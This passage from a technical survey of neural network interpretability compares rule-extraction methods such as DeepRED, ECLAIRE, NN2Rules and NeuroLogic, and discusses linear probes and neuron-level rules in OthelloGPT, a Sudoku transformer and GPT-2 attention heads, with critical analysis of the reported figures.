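The comparison covered six datasets. XOR is an artificial dataset in which each case has ten random numbers and the label is 1 if exactly one of the first two rounds to 1. MB-ER and MB-HIST use about 1,000 gene measurements per patient to predict a breast tumour's hormone-receptor status and tissue type, respectively. MAGIC and MiniBooNE come from particle physics, and Letters contains images of the 26 capital letters, each image summarised as 16 numbers. In the table, the columns for extraction methods show accuracy followed by fidelity, both as percentages, and the other columns show only accuracy.

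| Dataset | Cases | Network | C5.0 | PedC5.0 | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1,000 | 96.6 | 52.6 | 52.6 / 53.0 | 87.3 / 88.1 | 88.4 / 88.2 | 91.8 / 91.4 |
| MB-ER | 1,980 | 97.9 | 91.1 | 92.7 / 93.0 | 92.0 / 92.3 | 91.9 / 92.3 | 94.1 / 94.7 |
| MB-HIST | 1,695 | 91.2 | 89.7 | 87.9 / 89.3 | 88.9 / 89.3 | 89.4 / 89.4 | 88.9 / 89.4 |
| MAGIC | 19,020 | 86.3 | 81.6 | 82.8 / 85.4 | 78.7 / 81.0 | 78.6 / 81.1 | 84.6 / 87.4 |
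| MiniBooNE | 130,065 | – | 91.7 | 91.5 / 94.1 | 84.2 / 86.4 | 85.2 / 87.3 | 91.4 / 94.6 |
| Letters | 20,000 | 95.0 | 63.1 | 60.8 / 60.3 | 4.1 / 4.1 | 4.2 / 4.0 | 55.7 / 55.7 |

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that the MiniBooNE network was 97.9% accurate, but this is inconsistent with the other figures. ECLAIRE's rules were 91.4% accurate and disagreed with the network on 5.4% of cases, so the network could have been at most 96.8% accurate.

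The average number of rules varied much more than the accuracy:

| Dataset | C5.0 | PedC5.0 | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1 | 1 | 9,149.8 | 3,337 | 87 |
| MB-ER | 17.6 | 21.8 | 4,141.4 | 1,572.6 | 48.4 |
| MB-HIST | 8.2 | 12.8 | 598.8 | 71.4 | 30 |
| MAGIC | 33.2 | 57.8 | 5,142.6 | 3,616.8 | 396.2 |
| MiniBooNE | 114.2 | 150.6 | 262.8 | 1,182.6 | 1,484.8 |
| Letters | 468.6 | 468 | 16,202.8 | 13,144.2 | 1,219.4 |

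The last table gives the running time in seconds, followed by memory in gigabytes. Dashes stand for three doubtful figures.

| Dataset | PedC5.0 | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0.2 / 0.3 | 391 / 20.4 | 116 / – | 4.2 / 0.5 |
| MB-ER | 21 / 1.7 | 329 / 13.3 | – / 7.3 | 61 / 9.5 |
| MB-HIST | 17 / 0.3 | 523 / 1.8 | 129 / – | 54 / 4.8 |
| MAGIC | 2.7 / 0.9 | 708 / 11.7 | 356 / 8.5 | 58 / 1.3 |
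| MiniBooNE | 87 / 17.6 | 3,983 / 22.4 | 2,981 / 20.0 | 2,931 / 3.6 |
| Letters | 4.7 / 1.5 | 2,849 / 46.1 | 1,577 / 37.9 | 473 / 2.8 |

ECLAIRE matched or beat the other two decompositional methods on fidelity in every comparison, usually with far fewer rules. It was also faster, though it could run up to six threads at once while the other two had to process the layers in order. DeepRED's rule count on XOR had a standard deviation of 16,009.6, larger than its mean of 9,149.8, so a few runs must have produced enormous rule sets. ECLAIRE's standard deviation on XOR was 16. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute DeepRED's variation to substitution, because decision trees change a lot when the training data change slightly, and substitution multiplies those differences.

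On the two largest tasks, DeepRED and REM-D finished within the six-hour limit only when their trees were very coarse. On MiniBooNE, the coarse trees kept DeepRED's rule set small but lowered its accuracy. On Letters, both methods were about as accurate as picking one of the 26 letters at random.

The comparison with PedC5.0 is more informative because it shows what the hidden layers contribute. They made a large difference on XOR, where PedC5.0 found no useful rule because neither of the two relevant numbers predicts the label alone and a tree picks one condition at a time. The network's hidden neurons combine the two numbers, which probably gives ECLAIRE's trees useful values to split on. But PedC5.0 used only the original cases, and a pedagogical method that generates more, as TREPAN does, might have done better. ECLAIRE also needed 87 rules for a pattern that four rules describe, two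 for each label.

On the other five datasets, the hidden layers helped little or not at all. ECLAIRE's fidelity was 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points higher than PedC5.0's on four of them and 4.6 points lower on Letters, and it used two to ten times as many rules. On MB-HIST, neither the network nor any rule set matched the 91.3% accuracy of always predicting the more common tumour type. However, when given one tumour of each type, ECLAIRE scored them in the right order about 77% of the time, compared with 73% for PedC5.0.

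Letting ECLAIRE use the original inputs as an additional layer raised its fidelity on Letters to 64.7%, above PedC5.0's 60.3%. *CGXplain* (2023) goes further by starting with pedagogical rules and adding a rule from a hidden layer only if it improves them. This seems sensible because the hidden layers added little on most tasks.

### Exact rules from the weights

DeepRED and ECLAIRE fit trees to activations, so their rules are approximations. NN2Rules (Lal and Mithal, 2022) computes rules from the weights and needs no training cases. It works with ReLU neurons, which output their total input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Earlier decompositional methods assumed that neurons were nearly on or off, but a ReLU neuron can output any positive number.

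Lal and Mithal's example is a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe. The inputs are its colour (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big), and each value has its own on-off input:

n₁ = ReLU(4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)

n₂ = ReLU(3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)

The output is "ripe" if n₁ + n₂ − 1 is at least 0. For a medium red tomato, n₁ is 4 + 2 − 5 = 1 and n₂ is 3 + 3 − 5 = 1, so the final total is 1 and the answer is "ripe". A big red tomato gives the same result. For every other tomato both neurons output 0, and the total is −1. The whole network therefore reduces to two rules:

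- IF red AND medium THEN ripe
- IF red AND big THEN ripe

NN2Rules describes each neuron by a list of conditions, each paired with the linear formula that applies when the condition holds. For n₁, the formula is "medium + big" if the tomato is red and 0 if it is yellow. To describe a neuron in the next layer, the method joins the conditions of the incoming neurons with AND, adds up their formulas using the network's weights, and finds when the total is positive. For ReLU networks, the extracted rules give the same output as the network on every possible input, so their fidelity is 100%.

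The networks in Lal and Mithal's experiments had only nine hidden neurons, six in one layer and three in the next. The datasets had six to nine inputs, each with a few possible values.

| Dataset | Possible inputs | Rules | Rules that match a training case | Fidelity of those rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% |
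| Nursery admission | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% |

NN2Rules produced 12,802 rules to describe exactly when a network with nine hidden neurons predicts a high income. Listing every distinct high-income case in the training data would have taken 1,793 entries, though the list would not cover new cases. NN2Rules needs so many rules partly because it always uses the inputs in a fixed order. For example, if colour comes before size, it needs separate rules for big red tomatoes and big yellow ones instead of the single rule "IF big". Lal and Mithal introduced this restriction because it makes the rules much faster to combine.

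Keeping only the rules that match a training case shortens the list but weakens the guarantee. Lal and Mithal also measured fidelity on the test cases that the network got wrong. On the nursery data, the shortened list agreed with the network in only 53.1% of these cases, compared with 87.5% for a simplified version of TREPAN. On the cars data, the shortened list agreed more often than TREPAN, at 53.8% compared with 38.5%.

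The income network has only 108,864 possible inputs, so perfect fidelity didn't require examining its weights. A computer could run the network on every input and record the outputs. NN2Rules would have an advantage on networks with too many inputs to list, but these experiments don't include one.

For larger networks, even checking a proposed rule is hard. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that checking is co-NP-hard for rules whose conditions combine linear inequalities. A single input that breaks a rule refutes it, but no known algorithm can always show efficiently that no such input exists.

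### NeuroLogic

Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, tried a method called NeuroLogic on much larger networks. For each class, it picks a layer and finds neurons that are specific to that class and active for at least 95% of its training cases. It then finds the neurons in the previous layer that contribute most to these, ranking them by average weight times activation.

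Next, NeuroLogic gives each contributing neuron a threshold that separates the class from the others as well as possible. Each threshold defines a condition. For example, P₅ holds when neuron 5 is above its threshold. NeuroLogic then runs the training cases of the class through the network and records which conditions hold for each one. It joins the conditions in each distinct pattern with AND, then joins the patterns with OR to form the rule for the class.

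Geng and colleagues started with a network that classifies three species of iris and has two hidden layers of 12 neurons. After merging similar patterns, they obtained three rules:

- IF P₃ AND P₁₀ AND P₁₁ THEN Setosa
- IF P₅ AND P₆ AND P₉ THEN Virginica
- IF none of P₃, P₄, P₈, P₁₀ and P₁₁ THEN Versicolor

These rules made the same number of each kind of mistake as the network. No neurons are specific to versicolor, so the rules classify a flower as versicolor when the activity associated with the other two species is absent.

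For handwritten digits, Geng and colleagues used a network with four layers of 256 neurons. They took the rules' conditions from the first hidden layer, about 18 per digit. The rules were 89.4% accurate on new images, compared with 97.6% for the network. The paper doesn't report fidelity, but it must be between 87.0% and 91.7% given these two accuracies. DeepRED aborted every time they tried it on this network. DeepRED's own published test with digits used a network with 15 hidden neurons and only two classes.

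NeuroLogic therefore runs on networks that DeepRED can't handle, but its output isn't readable. It produced an average of 1,636.5 patterns per digit, or about 16,000 in total, from 60,000 training images. That is one pattern for every three or four images, so the list is closer to a record of what the neurons did than to a summary. Replacing the conditions with rules about pixels reduced accuracy to 83.4%.

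The largest test was on ResNet50, a 50-layer network that classifies photographs. NeuroLogic used only the output layer and the 15 neurons that contributed most to each class. With an average of 236 patterns per class, the rules were 71.3% accurate, compared with 76.1% for the network. To interpret a condition, the researchers found the part of a photograph where the neuron responded most and blanked it out. If the neuron fell below its threshold, they took this as evidence that the part mattered. They named the condition after looking at these parts in many photographs. One rule was "nose AND ears AND legs → English Springer", a breed of dog.

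That rule fitted all 892 photographs of English Springers that they checked. This measures the rule's coverage, but they don't report how often it also fitted other dogs. Read literally, the rule describes almost any dog, so if it is accurate, the neurons must respond to something more specific than their names suggest. The names also sometimes change. Geng and colleagues describe neuron 1196 as responding to the surroundings of a garbage truck in one passage and to the body of the truck in another.

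The rules also don't explain what happens in ResNet50 between the pixels and the last layer, which is most of the network. Other work suggests that this part is hard to describe with rules. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) searched each layer of several image networks for the best M-of-N rules. For the internal layers, it often found none that were both accurate and reasonably simple. Odense concludes that generally only the final layer has such rules. NeuroLogic can be applied to a very deep network because it covers only the last layer, which is the easiest to describe with rules.

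### Four rules for breast cancer

Small rule sets are possible when the task is easy. In *From MLPs to Logic* (2026), Alsowail, Ho and Mackie reported four rules that were 92% accurate on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which has 30 measurements for each of 569 tumours. Their method is pedagogical because it fits a decision tree to the network's outputs and does not use the weights or hidden activations. They describe the work as extracting exact logical structures from neural networks, but only the conversion of the tree into rules is meant to be exact.

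The tree produced 14 rules, which were about 89% accurate, compared with 94% for the network. Alsowail and colleagues then tried several ways of shortening the list. In one, they removed each rule, each pair of rules and each set of three in turn, which took 469 tests. Removing rule 3 reduced accuracy to 36%, while removing rules 5, 7 and 14 together raised it to 92%.

To get the four-rule version, Alsowail and colleagues calculated Shapley values, the quantity behind the SHAP scores in RuleSHAP, for rules instead of inputs. Rule 3 had by far the largest value, and most of the others were close to zero. They kept rules 3, 10, 11 and 13. On a second dataset, about diabetes, the same procedure reduced 31 rules to eight, which had an accuracy of 73%, compared with 77% for the network.

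Deleting rules made the model more accurate, possibly because the compiled version ignored the order in which the rules were meant to apply. Rules 13 and 14 each have a single condition, on a different measurement, so they can't both be complete paths through one tree. They were probably meant to apply only after earlier rules had failed. If the compiled version ignored that order, they would also fire on cases they weren't meant for.

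The 92% accuracy is weak evidence. The test set probably had 171 tumours, 30% of the 569, because the accuracies in the single-rule tests all match fractions of 171. In a set that size, the rise from 89% to 92% is a difference of about five tumours. If the Shapley selection used the same cases, the 92% is also biased upward. Alsowail and colleagues define fidelity but don't report it, and the accuracies alone are consistent with any fidelity from 86% to 98%.

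The experiment shows that four rules can do nearly as well as a network on this dataset. It doesn't test whether the method works on large networks, and Alsowail and colleagues leave broader testing to future work. Their removal tests also apply only to the rules, since deleting rule 3 doesn't change the network it came from.

### Mechanism or surrogate

Rules extracted from hidden activations can predict a network's output without describing how the network computes it. Suppose two hidden neurons are always active for the same training patients, but only the first is connected to the output neuron for admission. A tree fitted to the activations could use either one. A rule that uses the second would predict the network's output perfectly on those patients, even though that neuron has no effect on the output. DeepRED and ECLAIRE can both produce such rules. A method that reads the weights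 would detect the missing connection.

ECLAIRE also differs from the network's mechanism in that its rules for different layers vote on the answer, whereas the network passes information from one layer to the next. ECLAIRE is best understood as a surrogate that uses information from the hidden layers. This information was valuable on XOR but raised fidelity by at most two percentage points on the other tasks.

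NN2Rules comes closer to describing the mechanism, but only before its last step. Until then, its list for each neuron describes exactly what that neuron computes. The last step, substitution, makes the rules readable by removing the hidden neurons, so the final list relates inputs to answers without the intermediate steps.

Towell and Shavlik's rules come the closest of those covered here to a readable description of a mechanism. The rules keep "minus-35" and "minus-10" as intermediate conclusions, and each corresponds to neurons in the network. This worked because biologists had defined those neurons before training. In an ordinary network, someone has to work out what a neuron represents after training, as Geng and colleagues did with the dog's nose, and the label they give it may be wrong.

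Even if the neuron is named correctly, the network may not rely on it in the way the rule implies. Blanking out the nose in a photograph can change the activations of many neurons at once, so ablating that neuron alone is a more direct test.

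## Rules and probes applied to the same network

Geng and colleagues could not easily check the names they gave ResNet50's neurons. Board games make checking easier, because a short program can compute every fact about a position. Several groups have therefore tested probes and rules on OthelloGPT, a network with 25 million parameters. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained it on the game of Othello for *Emergent World Representations* (2022).

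In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. OthelloGPT receives only the list of squares played and must predict the legal next moves. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93% before training. Li and colleagues also picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorisation doesn't explain the network's accuracy.

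OthelloGPT is a transformer, the type of network used in current language models. It keeps a vector of 512 numbers for each move in the list and passes these vectors through eight layers, numbered 0 to 7. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information between the vectors. A block of 2,048 neurons then takes each vector as input and adds its output to that vector.

### Probes for the board

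Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each square from these vectors. For each label, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the 512 numbers, and it picks the label with the highest sum. With the labels "black", "white" and "empty", the linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares in every layer. Linear probes on an untrained network with random weights were wrong on 27% to 29%, so training seemed to have added little. Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that OthelloGPT represents the board, but not linearly.

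Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with labels for whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The table shows the percentage of squares that each probe labelled correctly. Picking the most common label for each square at each point in the game, without using the network, would score 61.8%.

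| Probe | First layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2 | 75.0 |
| With a hidden layer: black, white, empty | 63.4 | 98.7 |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 99.6 |

The labels make such a difference because the players alternate. If Black moves on odd turns, then

black = (mine AND odd turn) OR (yours AND even turn)

This is the XOR pattern, which no weighted sum can reproduce. A linear probe can still separate empty squares from occupied ones. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that classified all of them correctly and assigned disc colours at random would be right on about 76% of squares, close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues measured.

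A low probe score does not show that the information is missing, because the probe's designer may have chosen labels that don't match how the network encodes it. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions", and doubt there is always one natural choice of labels. If a network that predicts gravity stored the square of the distance between two objects, one person could call it a non-linear representation of distance and another a linear representation of squared distance.

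The finding also holds for other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes for "mine" and "yours" also succeed on a single-layer version of OthelloGPT. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on the game and concluded that all of them learn the board layout.

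To find out whether OthelloGPT uses this representation, Nanda and colleagues edited it. Let x be the vector in some layer and d the probe's direction for "this square is mine". They replaced x with

x′ = x + αd

in every layer, where α sets the size of the push, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Without the edit, the predictions contained 2.72 errors on average, counting both missing legal moves and illegal ones. With it, they contained 0.10. Erasing a disc by pushing towards "empty" worked even better, cutting the errors from 2.73 to 0.02. Li and colleagues had obtained similar results with a more complicated edit based on their non-linear probe, even for boards that no legal game can produce.

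### When the probe learns the property itself

A standard objection to the non-linear probe is that the list of moves determines the board, so a powerful probe might compute the board from traces of the moves instead of reading a representation that the network had already built. Li and colleagues' untrained network is one check on this. The same kind of probe, applied to that network, had access to the same moves in scrambled form but got about a quarter of the squares wrong.

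Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed another check. They studied probes that read each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45. "Dog" might get label 17, which would then be the right answer wherever "dog" occurred. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can score well only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang defined

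selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes predicted parts of speech equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden neurons could learn almost any labelling of the words. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Shrinking the hidden layer made the probe more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a popular way to constrain probes by randomly switching off some of their inputs during training, did not reliably improve selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as a baseline for judging a probe's accuracy.

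Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the objection itself. They treat probing as an estimate of the information that the activations R carry about a property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. The difference between them is the information the activations carry about the property. Any probe gives a lower bound on this information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound, so researchers should use the best one they can train. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and activations that encode the answer.

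But Pimentel and colleagues also point out that a model's activations cannot contain more information about a sentence than the sentence itself. Similarly, the list of moves already determines the Othello board, so there would be no reason to probe the network if presence were all that mattered. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field needs a definition of how easy information is to extract. Linear probes seem a reasonable choice for questions about mechanism, because the network's own neurons also start from weighted sums. If a linear probe can extract a property, a neuron in the next layer could also compute it in a single step.

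The dispute over control tasks has continued. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction between a rich representation and a probe that learns the task. They also find that control tasks and the alternative baseline of Pimentel and colleagues are nearly equivalent and tend to favour the same probes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a probe's success on a control task comes from the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang's figures support this doubt. The same linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task with ELMo's first layer but only about 65% with its second, probably because the first layer makes it easier to tell words apart. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the code needed to transmit the labels, which is stable across probe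 settings and needs no tuning for selectivity.

### Decision trees for single neurons

The probes show that OthelloGPT keeps track of the board, but they don't show how its neurons turn the board into legal moves. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for rules that explain this step. They described each position by 320 yes-or-no facts: whether each of the 64 squares is mine, yours or empty, which square was just played, and which discs that move flipped. For every neuron, they used 6,000 games to fit a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activation from these facts. Each tree checks at most four facts to make a prediction.

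An activation is a number, so Singh and colleagues measured the fit of each tree with

R² = 1 − (squared error of the tree) / (squared error of always predicting the average)

This is a kind of fidelity, but to one neuron instead of the whole network. R² was above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, or 45%.

The trees fitted better than two alternatives. One was Lasso, which predicts the activation from a weighted sum and pushes most of the weights to zero. The other was RIPPER, the rule learner that Lehr and colleagues tried on genetic data, which predicted only whether a neuron was on or off. (A neuron counted as on above 10% of its maximum activation.)

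Lasso fits a weighted sum, which cannot express AND. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 when three conditions all hold and 0 otherwise. If the eight combinations of the conditions are equally common, the best weighted sum has an R² of only 0.43, while a decision tree that checks the three conditions in turn has an R² of 1.

Turning a tree into a DNF takes three steps:

1. Sort the ends of the tree into "on" and "off". For trees that predict a number, Singh and colleagues chose the threshold that makes the values within each group as similar as possible.
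2. Write each path to an "on" end as one rule of the DNF.
3. Simplify the conditions. "E2 is not yours AND E2 is not empty" becomes "E2 is mine".

A researcher can then search the rules for a pattern such as "C0 is empty AND D1 is yours AND E2 is mine". These squares lie on a diagonal, so a disc on C0 would trap the one on D1. The search returns the neurons whose DNF is true for that pattern.

Both the rules and the probes depend on the choice of labels. With "black" and "white" instead of "mine" and "yours", the diagonal pattern would need two rules, one per player, each with an extra condition for whose turn it is. Singh and colleagues could keep the rules short because Nanda and colleagues had already found better labels. Singh and colleagues also fitted trees to the probes' readings of the network instead of the true board, and those trees worked about as well.

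A tree might pick a square that only correlates with the one that matters. To check for this, Singh and colleagues also compared each neuron's incoming weights with the probes' directions to see which squares could affect the neuron. The trees picked facts that overlapped with these squares more than the facts Lasso or RIPPER picked.

### Removing the neurons behind a rule

Singh and colleagues first tested the rules together by replacing all neurons whose trees had an R² above 0.7 with the trees' outputs, one layer after another. The network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the same neurons, or fixing them at their average activation, made accuracy fall sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore preserve most of the information the rest of the network uses from these neurons.

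A second test targeted individual rules. For each of the 60 squares that players can use, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They randomly made one pattern the target and the other the control, then zeroed the neurons whose rules fit the target pattern. If the rules are right, the move's probability should fall much more in positions where only the target pattern makes it legal than in positions where only the control pattern does.

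| Effect on the move | 60 squares, target | 60 squares, control | 48 squares, target | 48 squares, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Falls below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The 48 squares leave out the 12 nearest the centre, where the test worked poorly. On these 48, the probability fell below 1% of its original value ten times as often in the target positions as in the controls. But Singh and colleagues left out the other 12 after seeing the results, so the ratio for all 60 squares, about four, is safer to use.

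The control makes this result good evidence that the neurons contribute to the pattern in their rules. The result also shows how incomplete the rules are, since even on the 48 squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two-thirds of the target positions. Singh and colleagues infer that OthelloGPT has other ways of predicting these moves.

More than half of the neurons in layer 5 fell short of the threshold, and an R² of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variation in a neuron's activation unexplained. A tree of depth four cannot express an AND of five conditions. Fitting one tree per neuron also misses anything that several neurons or the attention heads represent jointly. Because people named all 320 facts beforehand, no tree could reveal a property of the board that nobody had thought of.

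### A transformer that solves Sudoku

In Sudoku, the player fills a 9 × 9 grid so that each digit appears once in every row, column and 3 × 3 box. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles, and it solved 97.5% of new ones. They then trained three sets of linear probes on its activations from just after it had read all the clues.

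| Question for the probe | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in this cell? | 81 | 80% |
| Can this digit still go in this cell? | 729 | 100% |
| Is this digit already in this row, column or box? | 243 | 100% |

As with Othello, the most obvious labels gave the worst result. Accuracy alone does not distinguish the other two sets, but the directions of the probes do. A digit can go in a cell only if the cell's row, column and box all lack it. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. If the network has a separate direction for each row, column and box, all at right angles, and the direction for a cell is the sum of its three, then two cells that share only a row would have a cosine similarity of 1/3, and cells that share a row and a box would have 2/3. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33 and 0.65, and nearly 0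 for cells that share nothing. The network therefore seems to keep track of rows, columns and boxes, from which the information about cells follows.

They also found neurons that match a rule human solvers use. A "naked single" is an empty cell where only one digit can still go. In the last layer, 91 of the 3,456 neurons were much more active when a particular cell was a naked single than when it had any other number of possible digits. Of the 81 cells, 71 had one such neuron and ten had two.

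It would be natural to assume that these neurons work out the missing digit, but their outgoing weights raise the scores of all nine digits in the cell by nearly the same amount. The correct digit was already ahead of the other eight in 98.8% of cases before the signal reached these neurons. The rule for such a neuron is therefore:

- IF exactly one digit can still go in this cell THEN fill this cell next

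To test this, Kniazev and Fijalkow fixed the neurons for one of the singles at their average activation in 1,000 positions with two naked singles. The probability of the correct digit in that cell fell by 0.59 on average. The score of the other naked single rose slightly, so the neurons mainly affect their own cell.

This rule is short only because it uses the count of possible digits. If it instead used which digits are in the cell's row, column and box, it would have to cover three ways of ruling out each of the other eight digits. There are nine choices for the remaining digit, so the DNF would have 9 × 3⁸ = 59,049 rules. Singh and colleagues' trees, which had at most four questions in a row, could not have found the rule from those facts.

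### Presence, response and use

Probes alone can't show whether a network uses the information they detect. Rules for neurons have a similar limit, because they describe when a neuron responds but not what the network does with that response.

OthelloGPT's behaviour late in the game illustrates the problem for probes. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the probes first read the whole board correctly with the layer at which the network's predictions were first right. From about the middle of the game, the predictions were often right at an earlier layer than the board readings. The network may have a simpler method when few squares are empty. But editing its internal representation of the board in these late positions still changed the predicted moves as intended, so the network seems to use the board as well, which the probes alone could not have shown.

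A rule can also be correct without showing what a neuron does. Singh and colleagues examined the four neurons whose trees best predicted whether the last move had flipped the disc on G2. Two of them wrote "G2 is yours" into the network's vector, as expected. The other two responded to the same event but did something else connected with G2.

Interventions can also mislead if they aren't compared with an arbitrary change. Kniazev and Fijalkow edited the directions for a cell's row, column and box so that they encoded a digit as already present. This changed the network's top prediction in more than 99% of cases in the middle layers, which they take as proof that the network uses these directions. But the same edit also changed 95% to 99% of predictions in the first three layers, where they had concluded that the representation doesn't exist yet. They don't report a test with random directions,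 so some of the effect may come simply from disturbing the network. Their test of the naked-single neurons is more convincing because it also measured a second cell in the same puzzle.

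## Mechanistic methods that produce rules from language models

A few hundred facts describe an Othello position completely, so Singh and colleagues could list them all before looking for rules. Nobody can write such a list for ordinary text, so the conditions in rules about a language model must come from another source. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) takes these conditions from an SAE's dictionary of features. Sovrano and colleagues' MechaRule, which searches for the neurons behind a rule, uses a second language model to propose the conditions.

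### What an attention head computes

Where OthelloGPT keeps a vector for each move, a language model keeps one for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. An attention head uses three matrices of weights to copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. W_Q turns the current token's vector xₜ into a query. W_K and W_V turn each vector xᵢ, up to and including the current one, into a key and a value. The head then gives each token i an attention weight

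aᵢ = exp(W_Q xₜ · W_K xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(W_Q xₜ · W_K xⱼ)

and outputs the weighted sum of the values, Σᵢ aᵢ W_V xᵢ. The attention weights add up to 1, so when one token gains attention the others lose it.

Friedman and colleagues wanted to know when an output feature u, a direction in the head's output, is active. They used an SAE to rewrite each input vector as a sum of features, xᵢ ≈ Σₖ fₖ(xᵢ) dₖ, where dₖ is the direction of feature k and fₖ(xᵢ) is how active it is at token i. Substituting this into the head's formulas produces two kinds of numbers that depend only on weights and not on any text:

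value score of k = (W_V dₖ) · u

attention score of q and k = (W_Q d_q) · (W_K dₖ)

The value score is the amount by which feature k raises or lowers u when the head attends to a token where k is active. The attention score measures how strongly a current token with feature q attends to a token with feature k. The activation of u is then

ReLU( Σᵢ aᵢ Σₖ fₖ(xᵢ) × value score of k )

and each aᵢ is proportional to

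exp( Σ_q Σₖ f_q(xₜ) fₖ(xᵢ) × attention score of q and k )

### Skip-grams, absence and counting

If both scores are high, the result is a skip-gram rule, so called because other words can come between the two it matches. Friedman and colleagues give the example "[Canadian city] ... speaks → English", which promotes "English" when "speaks" appears after a Canadian city. A high attention score with a negative value score produces an absence rule, such as "[Montreal] ... speaks ↛ English", which suppresses "English".

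An example with invented numbers shows how these rules interact. Suppose "speaks" has an attention score of 2 with the feature for Vancouver and 3 with the feature for Montreal, and their value scores are 1 and −0.2, respectively. The five other tokens in the text, including "speaks" itself, all have scores of 0.

| Cities mentioned before "speaks" | Attention to Vancouver | Attention to Montreal | Activation of the "English" feature |
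|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver | 0.60 | – | 0.60 |
| Vancouver, Montreal | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Vancouver, Montreal twice | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Vancouver twice, Montreal twice | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

Mentioning Montreal cuts the activation from 0.60 to 0.10. Most of this drop comes from Vancouver losing attention, and only 0.12 comes from Montreal's negative value score.

The last two rows show a counting rule. With these scores, the feature is active only if the text mentions Vancouver more than about half as often as Montreal. A counting rule can also depend on a single word. For example, a second mention of Vancouver without Montreal would raise the activation from 0.60 to 0.75. Friedman and colleagues found a feature in the first layer of their model that tends to be more active when the word "games" appears several times.

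### How well skip-grams describe a feature

Friedman and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 144 attention heads in 12 layers. They trained a separate SAE with 2,048 features on the output of each head. For the input features they used an existing SAE with 24,576 features, so each output feature has about 604 million possible pairs of query and key features. To shorten the search, they took the 100 key features with the highest value scores and, for each one, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores.

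They ranked the remaining 10,000 pairs in two ways. The simpler one multiplies the two scores and needs no text. The other uses a small set of sample texts to measure how much the output feature would change if a pair's attention score changed slightly. A feature's description is an OR of the top-ranked skip-grams, so it is a DNF with two conditions per rule.

The pair "If ... then" explains most of the behaviour of one first-layer feature. Explaining another, which responds to texts about cars, requires many pairs, such as "vehicle ... cruise" and "truck ... seat".

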